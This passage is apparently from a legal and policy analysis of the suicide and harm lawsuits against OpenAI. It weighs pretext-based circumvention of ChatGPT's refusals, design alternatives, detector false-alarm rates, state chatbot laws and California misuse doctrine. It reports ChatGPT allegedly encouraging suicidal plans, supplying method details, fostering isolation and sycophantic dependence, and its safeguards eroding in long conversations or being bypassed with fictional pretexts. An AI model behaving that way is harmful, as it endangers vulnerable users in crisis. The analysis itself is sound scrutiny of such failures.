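| Adam Raine, 16 | Suicidal thoughts, attempts and plans | Many referrals, and resistance on 21 March | Fiction, which ChatGPT had mentioned first |
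| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Suicidal thoughts, then an imminent plan | A few referrals, and a notice promising a human | None in his parents' account |
| Joshua Enneking | An imminent plan | A promise of police involvement, which came to nothing | None mentioned |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Unclear | None mentioned | Unclear |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56 | Paranoid beliefs | None mentioned | None mentioned; he apparently believed what he wrote |
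| Bowen Wan, 31 | That she was stopping her medication | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Suicidal thoughts, and posts for after his death | None mentioned | None mentioned |

If the Shamblins' account of one night is broadly accurate, these cases are enough to reject circumvention as a general explanation. Shamblin told ChatGPT exactly what he was about to do, and it encouraged him without having to be deceived. His parents say he was using GPT-4o, the same model Raine used, so Raine may not have needed his pretext to get some of the replies he did.

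The other cases are less comparable to *Raine* on practical information. OpenAI's argument in *Raine* is strongest where a user obtained facts that ChatGPT had at first withheld. Shamblin's parents complain mainly of encouragement and isolation, while Soelberg's and Habib's families complain mainly of harmful ideas. Only Enneking's and Lacey's lawyers allege anything similar to *Raine*, and their summaries leave out the part of the exchange that would show whether the users got around the safeguards. It remains possible that users usually have to disguise their purpose to get instructions, but not to get sympathy for a suicidal plan.

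The cases are also less independent than they look. The lawyers' summaries for Enneking and Lacey share a paragraph about GPT-4o's design almost word for word, and both call the suit "Hannah's case", apparently after Hannah Madden. The coordination motion gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the motion as a partisan presentation. The suits' shared story and wording may reflect a common defect in ChatGPT or a common template. But the lawyers filed the suits of 6 November 2025 almost three weeks before OpenAI's answer in *Raine*, so they can't have picked those clients to rebut it.

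Selection is the more serious problem. People who recover after ChatGPT steers them to a crisis line have no reason to sue. According to the motion, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in 10,000 of them mentioned suicide in a given week, that would be about 70,000 conversations. The safeguards would fail in 700 of those at a 1% failure rate and in 35,000 at a 50% rate, and either rate could lead to a few dozen lawsuits.

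The Shamblins cite one result that favors OpenAI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives GPT-4o a 100% score on tests involving self-harm instructions. The Lanier Law Firm argues that these tests created an illusion of safety because they used single prompts, while the product was built for long conversations. The objection is sound, given how conversations like Shamblin's went, but the score is still some evidence that GPT-4o usually refused a blunt opening request. If so, a user who got instructions from it had probably done more than ask once, whether by giving a false purpose or simply by talking to it for months.

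OpenAI does not rely on circumvention in every case. A woman is suing the company in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to make in *Shamblin*, where the user announced his plan, and in *Enneking*, where the user allegedly did so for hours.

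### Where the lawsuits stand

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of the Californian suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate and uses the same law firm. By August the proceeding had passed to Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

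Focal News counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December 2026. The court does not appear to have set a trial date. Coordination mostly affects preparation, and according to the November motion, the cases need not go to trial together. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees and collect terabytes of records. Those records could help overcome the selection problem if they include users who never sued and show how often ChatGPT refused such requests and what users wrote next.

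A major legal question in the proceeding is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If the court ruled that it is a service, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families reply that their claims are about design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Focal News describes the question as still open.

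The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk to chatbot characters, over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge treated the missing features Garcia complained of, such as age checks and a way to report problems, as product defects, separate from the ideas the chatbot expressed.

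Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. National Law Review writes that the court found the chatbot to be a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. The two readings are close, since the judge was ruling on whether the claims could go forward, and the parties settled before the claims were tested on the facts. The ruling does not bind California courts, and some California precedent is unfavourable to the families. In 2023 a judge there dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service than a product.

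If Judge Schulman follows the approach in *Garcia*, some of the cases will fare better than others. A notice of human help that never comes is a feature of the product, or at least looks like one to the user. Shamblin's and Enneking's families could therefore base a claim on it without asking the court to judge any ideas. Habib's father would have more difficulty with the part of his case about Stoic philosophy, but less with the allegation that ChatGPT continued the conversation after a 15-year-old asked whether he should kill himself.

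Two other defences depend on the same distinction. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives users a right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from civil claims over content that third parties supply, and social media companies have often relied on it successfully. It applies less clearly to a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the replies.

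The Soelberg estate's case is in federal court, outside the Californian proceeding. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because Adams's estate was already suing in state court over the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Legal Newsline reports the ruling as a setback for OpenAI. It was a procedural setback, but the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true or would make OpenAI liable.

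State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, filed on 14 October by the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states share lawyers and long identical passages, so their suits, too, amount to a single argument. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

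In *Raine*, OpenAI cites the user's efforts to get round its safeguards as a reason to blame him. The state attorneys general say some of those safeguards are easy to circumvent, and offer this as evidence that OpenAI misled people about safety. The more easily a 16-year-old could get past a refusal, the stronger the states' case, even if the same fact also helps OpenAI against his parents.

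## What could the developer have done, and at what cost to other users?

In a design-defect case, a court may weigh the benefits of a safer design against its drawbacks, including those for people who were never in danger. OpenAI has adopted some version of nearly every measure its critics proposed, mostly in the nine months after the Raines sued.

| Measure | In ChatGPT before Raine's death? | What OpenAI did later |
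|---|---|---|
| Keeping a disclosure in force | Partly: the model could use earlier messages in the same conversation | Training on context, and safety summaries across conversations, May 2026 |
| Refusing fictional pretexts | No separate rule | Announced for under-18s, September 2025 |
| Ending or pausing the conversation | No | No general rule announced |
| Switching to a more careful model | No | Tests began in September 2025 |
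| Limiting session length | No | Break reminders, August 2025; optional quiet hours for teenagers, September 2025 |
| Human review of possible self-harm | None that OpenAI has described | For linked teenagers, September 2025; for adults with a trusted contact, May 2026 |
| Alerts to parents | No | September 2025 |
| Alerts to a trusted contact | No | May 2026 |
| Age prediction | No | January 2026 |

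The dates don't show what was feasible in April 2025, when Raine died, but Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that a competitor, Character.AI, had introduced similar parental controls that March.

### Keeping a disclosure in force

In the simplest version of this measure, a classifier detects a statement of suicidal intent and switches the rest of the conversation to a stricter mode. Every later message then reaches the model with an instruction from the developer to withhold information about methods, whatever reason the user gives. The safeguard therefore doesn't depend on the model giving enough weight to something the user wrote 80 messages ago. OpenAI probably had the tools to build this in April 2025. It had software that scored messages for self-harm, and that month it rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions overnight to curb sycophancy.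 How well this would have worked on GPT-4o is unknown.

OpenAI's later approach relies more on training the model to notice context, and the gains OpenAI has published are for that approach. Ordinary users seem to lose little. When OpenAI compared everyday chats with and without safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference. But an average over everyday chats would barely reflect the trouble for someone who was suicidal last year and is now writing a memoir about it.

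It is hard to say how long the caution should last. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past attempts and self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk, which is a reason to remember a disclosure for a long time. But they also write that people can move towards crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, which is a reason to let the caution lapse. A note that somebody was recently suicidal is also very sensitive information for a company to hold. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on how long the caution should last, and keeps its summaries for "a limited time", without giving a figure.

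The developer could enforce a rule against fictional pretexts only after a user says they are suicidal, so a novelist who had said no such thing would notice no difference. OpenAI's clearest distinction is instead by age. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with a teenager "even in a creative writing setting". The adult rule still applies to a 23-year-old who has just described a suicide plan.

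A rule based on disclosure has gaps too. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got around a chatbot's refusals while suicidal by claiming an academic purpose. Someone who makes the same claim without disclosing anything would not trigger the stricter mode. A psychiatric nurse who pastes in a patient's words might trigger it by mistake.

### Ending the conversation, or limiting its length

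Adam's father, Matthew Raine, wants a much firmer rule. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators in October 2025, he said that conversations about self-harm "should not take place between minors and ChatGPT, period". He argued that they take the place of conversations with people who could intervene.

Many specialists are wary of "hard stops", in which a chatbot gives a crisis number and nothing else. Saltz and Leibowicz quote McBain and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that such referrals may help but could also be "a missed opportunity". By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some avoid helplines because they fear involuntary admission to a psychiatric ward. Nepal and colleagues add that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, and that most people who see a crisis line while searching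 online about suicide don't call it. A hard stop might therefore fail the people in most danger.

This supports continuing the conversation, but not answering questions about methods. Safety planning, a standard clinical technique, includes making the means of suicide harder to reach, and detailed information about a method can make them easier to reach. A chatbot could firmly refuse to give that information and still keep talking with the user. OpenAI's written rules already called for roughly this in 2025, so the harder problem was getting the model to do it reliably.

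The clinical evidence is also limited because much of it concerns human therapists and helplines. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which kinds of continued engagement by a chatbot best lead people to seek help.

A pause might do more good if a person took over. In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one provider introduces a patient directly to another. Saltz and Leibowicz report research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that escalated self-harm cases to direct human support. Zane Shamblin allegedly saw a notice promising this kind of support on his last night, but he never received it.

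Time limits are cruder. OpenAI announced break reminders in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), but users can dismiss these pop-ups at once by clicking "Keep chatting". A daily cap would be stricter. The Raines say their son was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, and a two-hour limit would have cut that by nearly half. If ChatGPT had the same small chance of failing at every turn, halving the turns would roughly halve the expected number of failures.

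A time limit would do less to prevent early failures. In Salmani and Lewis's tests, most of the decline in safe replies happened by the sixth reply, which a user can reach in minutes. Time can also run out in the middle of a crisis, with much the same effect as a hard stop, unless the developer makes an exception or hands the user over to someone.

### A more careful model, and the end of GPT-4o

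In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would route conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models because, in tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted manipulation. OpenAI had reasoning models before April 2025, but it did not introduce the router that chooses between models until that summer.

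Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the tests in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. He was responding to "strong reactions" from people who had chosen GPT-4o and found another model answering them. The router switches models temporarily, one message at a time. A practical question that looks ordinary by itself might therefore go back to the less careful model, even an hour after a disclosure, unless the router also considers earlier messages.

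In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its policies on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less frequent. But OpenAI had also introduced an improved model and other safeguards over the same period, so the figure doesn't show how much the switching helped. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations about suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

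OpenAI could also have withdrawn GPT-4o altogether. It briefly removed the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that these users had wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Outside developers could still use it.

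Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users can be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them took the loss of GPT-4o badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes users trying to recreate it. Abruptly withdrawing a chatbot may put some people who are this attached to it at risk.

Keeping the model also did harm, if the allegations in another case are right. IBTimes UK reports that Bowen Wan, who had allegedly followed GPT-4o's plan for stopping her seizure medication, died on about 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI retired the model. If OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT, she could not have got that plan from it there. By October 2025, OpenAI knew that clinicians rated GPT-4o's answers about suicide much worse than its successor's, and it was relying on the router to move sensitive conversations elsewhere.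 Such a router may not classify a request for a dosing schedule as acute distress.

OpenAI also faced complaints that ChatGPT was too cautious. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, the company promised to work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

### How many alarms would be false?

Stricter modes, model switches and alerts all depend on a detector, and suicidal planning is rare enough that even a good detector will mostly flag people who are not planning suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* uses a figure of about 800 million weekly users, which would make that 1.2 million people. A detector that was right 99% of the time, both for them and for everyone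 else, would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million.

| Users in one week | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million who show planning or intent | 1,188,000 | 12,000 |
| 798.8 million others | 7,988,000 | 790,812,000 |

The detector flags almost 9.2 million people, and only about 13% of those flags are correct. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its problem to screening for a rare disease. The 0.15% figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI had to detect such conversations to count them, and it warns that the estimate may change materially.

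A developer can raise the threshold for flagging a user. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other users but caught 80% of those at risk, about 55% of its flags would be correct, and it would miss 240,000 people a week. The developer can also look for repeated flags instead of single ones, such as the weekly rise the Raines describe. Some errors would remain, because a crime writer or a nurse may set off the detector every week for the same innocent reason.

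A correct flag identifies someone who is talking about suicide, but it does not predict that the person will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

How much these errors matter depends on what the flag does. If it makes ChatGPT ask how the user is feeling and withhold details about methods, 8 million people are slightly inconvenienced, but a system that sent police to their homes would be indefensible. Human review falls between these two responses. At five minutes per case, reviewing 9.2 million flags would take about 765,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of some 19,000 people. OpenAI says it uses "a small team", so its reviewers can see only a small fraction of what a detector like this one would flag.

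The false-alarm figure is thus a strong objection to notifying someone about every flag, but a much weaker one to the stricter mode, which could have applied to Raine without anyone reading his messages.

### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

When staff reviewers see signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and says it would rather act than stay silent. Parents can also set quiet hours, when ChatGPT doesn't work. Raine's last conversation took place early in the morning, so an overnight block could have prevented it on the account he used.

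These controls help only families who set them up. A parent or teenager has to send an invitation, and the other has to accept it. Matthew Raine told the senators that he and his wife had thought ChatGPT was "simply a homework helper", and parents who believe that have little reason to link accounts. He also cited Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, who got past the new controls in minutes. OpenAI says that its guardrails "can be bypassed" by someone who is trying. But if the Raines had linked their son's account and the system had worked, an alert in March would have given them weeks to act.

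Adults can use a similar feature, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. Any message to the contact gives only the general reason and includes no part of the chat.

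Shamblin's final conversation lasted more than four hours, so an alert on that timetable could have gone out before it ended. But he would have had to name a contact beforehand, and his parents say he had been ignoring their calls. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how many people signed up or what happened after an alert, so the feature's effect is unknown.

Warning users that their words may reach someone else respects their choice, but it may lead some to say less. People already hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they fear the consequences, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. A teenager's words may reach a parent who is part of the problem.

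OpenAI has been more hesitant about the police. In September 2025 Altman wrote that the company would contact the authorities if a suicidal user under 18 was at risk of imminent harm and it could not reach the parents. Thirteen days later, OpenAI said it was still working out the process. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, though they relied partly on OpenAI's statement from August 2025. They also report that police rescues can be dangerous for members of some minority groups.

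### Estimating a user's age

Rules for teenagers work only if the system can identify teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model predicts age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. If the model predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits certain content, including depictions of self-harm. OpenAI says it applies the teenage settings when the prediction is uncertain.

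The system errs in both directions. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million weekly users under 18, about 12 million would be under adult rules. If they showed suicidal planning at the general weekly rate of 0.15%, about 18,000 would do so each week without the teenage protections.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that ChatGPT has mistaken some adults for minors, and that they object to giving up private information to correct the error. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside company, Persona, may ask for a live selfie or government ID. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of age.

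Age prediction may have little bearing on *Raine*. The parents in *Raine* allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that their son was 16. If so, OpenAI could have used his recorded age without having to estimate it.

### The comparison with copyright

The Raines and Wan's parents both argue that OpenAI's limits on copyrighted text prove it could build a firm barrier when it wanted to. In their complaint, Wan's parents allege that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

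Copyright filters are weak evidence that OpenAI could have prevented replies that console or isolate a user, such as ChatGPT's remarks about Raine's mother. A developer can check whether a draft reply reproduces a chapter of a novel by comparing the two texts, and the result doesn't depend on who is asking. A sympathetic message to a lonely teenager has no original to compare it with, and the same words might comfort one person and encourage another to keep a dangerous secret.

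Usable details about a suicide method are a closer match, because a classifier can look for them in the draft reply and block it whatever purpose the user has given. OpenAI was already blocking some replies that broke its safety rules. The task is harder than matching text, since the same facts can be worded in many ways and also appear in medical and forensic material. The classifier would wrongly block some replies to clinicians, researchers and novelists. Most of them could find the information elsewhere, whereas the harm from a mistaken answer to someone in crisis may be irreversible. The plaintiffs have a good argument that OpenAI could have blocked these details regardless of the user's stated purpose, though the error rate would still matter.

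Medical advice is a harder case because so many people want it. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, IBTimes UK reports. Banning discussion of medication would affect many of them. Refusing to draw up a schedule for stopping a seizure drug without a doctor would affect far fewer, and would have covered what Wan's parents describe.

### What state laws now require

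California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). They must publish the protocol's details (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). They must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

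The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) notes that it excludes chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but warns that the line may not always be clear. ChatGPT has many uses besides companionship, but the law's wording probably covers it.

The duty to refer would have changed little for Raine, since by OpenAI's count ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. All 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested would also have met that duty. The duty to prevent harmful content is more demanding, although the law requires operators to maintain a protocol and sets no maximum failure rate.

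California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which includes a statute called Adam's Law. It was one of a set of bills on children's use of the internet, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) sets out the main duties:

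- Operators must determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children.
- Operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot.
- Their crisis protocols must provide for certain actions when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm.
- By default, a child can use the chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent or guardian can change this.
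- Persistent memory of conversations is off by default, with some different provisions for children aged 16 and over.

Switching off memory makes it harder for a chatbot to build an intimate relationship with a child, but it could also erase the record that the child was suicidal last week. OpenAI says its safety summaries are not general long-term memory. Whether the law makes the same distinction could matter a great deal to a suicidal 15-year-old who starts a new chat.

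Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Colorado's will require "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors. Lori and Avery Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter died by suicide in 2020 after using a chatbot, opposed the Colorado measure. In a letter to lawmakers, quoted in Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026), they wrote that it gives parents a "false sense of safety" and would shield technology companies from liability.

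Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, protects adults as well. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) explains that operators must detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer the user to help and take reasonable measures against content that encourages or facilitates self-harm, including eating disorders. They must also publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number won't show how often chatbots recommended help and then supplied the information the user had asked for.

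## Does misuse by the user relieve the maker in law?

In California, misuse by the user clears a maker completely only if the misuse was the sole cause of the harm and the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Misuse that doesn't meet both conditions can still reduce the damages. OpenAI's argument in *Raine* allows for both results, since the passage Thubron quotes says that Raine's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part".

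These rules come mainly from strict product liability, so they apply in full only if the court treats ChatGPT as a product. Foreseeability and the user's own fault matter in negligence too.

### Two ways to prove a defective design

The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a worker hurt while operating a loader. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's benefits do not outweigh its risks.

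Californian judges explain the law to juries using model instructions known as CACI. The instruction on consumer expectations, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), covers products "used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way", so a product has to be reasonably safe even under some misuse. The jury considers what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, not what Raine or his parents expected. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* describes this test as a minimum standard of performance and notes that jurors may draw on their own experience and on hindsight.

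A judge must first decide whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances in which it failed. This is possible even for a complicated product. If the test applies, the maker can't defend the design with expert evidence that it does more good than harm. OpenAI's best arguments about false alarms, novelists and nurses would then be irrelevant.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines say that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then give him detailed suicide instructions, or expect its safety features to degrade in normal use. The consumer expectations test suits ChatGPT's alleged replies on the last night, since nobody needs an engineer to explain why a chatbot should not assess a teenager's preparations for suicide. It suits the exchange of 21 March less well, because people may have no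 settled expectation of how a chatbot should treat someone who says he is working on a character. A judge might also want jurors to hear how a stricter rule would burden honest writers.

Under the risk-benefit test, the family would have to prove that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in the harm, and OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. *What Is the CACI 1204 Risk-Benefit Test in California Product Liability*, a guide from the law firm Bisnar Chase, lists the factors jurors weigh: how grave the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Plaintiff Magazine calls this a tougher path for plaintiffs, even though the maker carries the burden of proof on risks and benefits.

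Of the family's proposals, blocking usable details about suicide methods would probably do better on this test than ending every conversation about suicide, because it would burden other users less.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists as unsettled whether design-defect analysis works for large language models at all. No employee wrote ChatGPT's replies to Raine, and the same model can answer the same message differently. But people chose how to weight the reward signals, where to set the detector's threshold and whether a high score would stop anything, and the plaintiffs can argue that those choices are the design.

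A negligence claim may be no easier for OpenAI to defend than a strict liability claim. The Judicial Council's notes quote a 1998 decision, *Lambert v. General Motors*, in which the court found no practical difference between the two where both depend on a design defect. A California jury has also found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on 9 June 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge distinguished liability for design features from liability for content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

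A 2026 California Supreme Court ruling in a case about the drugmaker Gilead may give OpenAI some help. The court held that drugmakers have no duty to bring allegedly safer alternatives to market faster, as Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* reports. OpenAI could argue by analogy that it had no duty to release GPT-5 sooner, even though GPT-5 performed better than GPT-4o on conversations about suicide. The analogy is limited because the patients' negligence claim did not depend on the older drug being defective, whereas the Raines say GPT-4o was defective.

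### When misuse is a complete defence

A maker escapes strict liability altogether only if it proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and so should count as the sole cause of the harm. The wording comes from a 2013 revision of CACI No. 1245, drafted for the Judicial Council of California. CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a guide from an association for insurance claims professionals, quotes the same instruction.

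Foreseeable misuse is not a complete defence because the law expects makers to plan for it. In *Wright v. Stang Manufacturing* (1997), a California appeal court wrote that a manufacturer must foresee some misuse and take reasonable precautions to limit the harm. Power saws have guards largely because people put their hands where they shouldn't. If such carelessness always excused the maker, it would have little legal reason to fit a guard.

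The test is whether the maker could foresee the risk of harm, not the particular act. The family needs to show only a foreseeable risk that a suicidal user would give an untrue reason for asking. OpenAI did not have to predict that a 16-year-old would say he was building a character on a particular evening in March.

*Chavez v. Glock* (2012) shows how hard it can be for a maker to defeat a claim before trial by blaming the user. A police officer's three-year-old son shot him with a pistol the officer had failed to store safely. The officer blamed the pistol's design, and the manufacturer argued that the officer's own conduct was the sole cause. The appeal court refused to end the case on that ground, because foreseeability is a question for the jury unless the undisputed facts leave no room for reasonable disagreement.

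Makers sometimes win. In *Perez v. VAS* (2010), an appeal court upheld a finding that a worker's extreme misuse of an industrial rewinding machine was the sole cause of his injury, so there was no fault to divide.

Mondaq's *Products Liability Update* (2012) recounts how the committee that drafts California's jury instructions struggled for years with inconsistent decisions about whether the injured person must disprove misuse or the maker must prove it. The committee proposed changes after *Perez*. Under the current instructions, the plaintiff must first produce evidence of an injury during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The maker must then prove that misuse caused the injury. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* divides the burden the same way for strict liability claims of failure to warn.

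OpenAI would bear the burden of proving that a pretext produced a particular answer, so it would lose on that point if the full transcripts left a jury evenly split.

### Applying the defence to a pretext

Raine's claim on 21 March to be working on a character was foreseeable misuse, if it was misuse at all, because people often ask chatbots for help with fiction. ChatGPT had also raised the possibility of a writing project in its previous answer, and a company will struggle to call a user's response extraordinary when its own product has just prompted it.

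Going by the published excerpts, the pretext also wasn't the only cause of the harm. ChatGPT allegedly gave him practical answers before he used the pretext and again on his last night, when he claimed no fictional purpose. In *Huynh v. Ingersoll-Rand* (1993), an appeal court explained that misuse is a defence only when it, rather than a defect, causes the injury.

The sealed transcripts could strengthen OpenAI's position on causation, but the complete defence also requires that lying about a purpose be unforeseeable, and the transcripts could not show that. Even if OpenAI's account of the chats is right, a pretext alone should therefore at most reduce the damages. It is a separate question whether the suicide was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that the law treats as replacing OpenAI's conduct as the cause.

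Some forms of circumvention would give a developer a better argument. Someone who downloads an open model and retrains it to stop refusing has modified the product, and the altered version may behave in ways its developer never saw. An obscure technical attack is harder to classify, because developers pay testers to look for such attacks. Careful testing can therefore deprive a developer of a defence, since every attack it discovers becomes one it foresaw. But foresight doesn't prove that the product was defective, and a developer that had found an attack and made it difficult could still win on the risk-benefit test.

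### What did OpenAI know before April 2025?

OpenAI's public admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations came four months after Raine's death. How much that matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the family must show about foresight |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for the design | The use or misuse was reasonably foreseeable, whatever OpenAI actually knew |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The risk was known, or knowable from the science of the time |
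| Negligent failure to warn | OpenAI knew, or reasonably should have known, of the danger |
| Punitive damages | OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety, or acted with similar culpability |

The test for negligent warnings in Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023) again covers products "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Punitive damages are the hardest to get because California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence.

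There is strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw users giving false purposes. Its February 2025 Model Spec recognised that users might lie about why they were asking, and when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 it warned that jailbreaks could still produce forbidden content. Neither statement concerns a suicidal user who claims to be writing fiction, but OpenAI had also been training its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. It knew that people asked for these instructions and that people lied to chatbots, and it needed only to combine these facts to foresee that someone might lie to get them.

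The Raines themselves allege that OpenAI failed to warn of "the ease of circumventing" its safety features. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI had programmed it to, but plaintiffs may argue in the alternative. If their son did get round the safeguards, they can argue that OpenAI should have told parents how easy it was.

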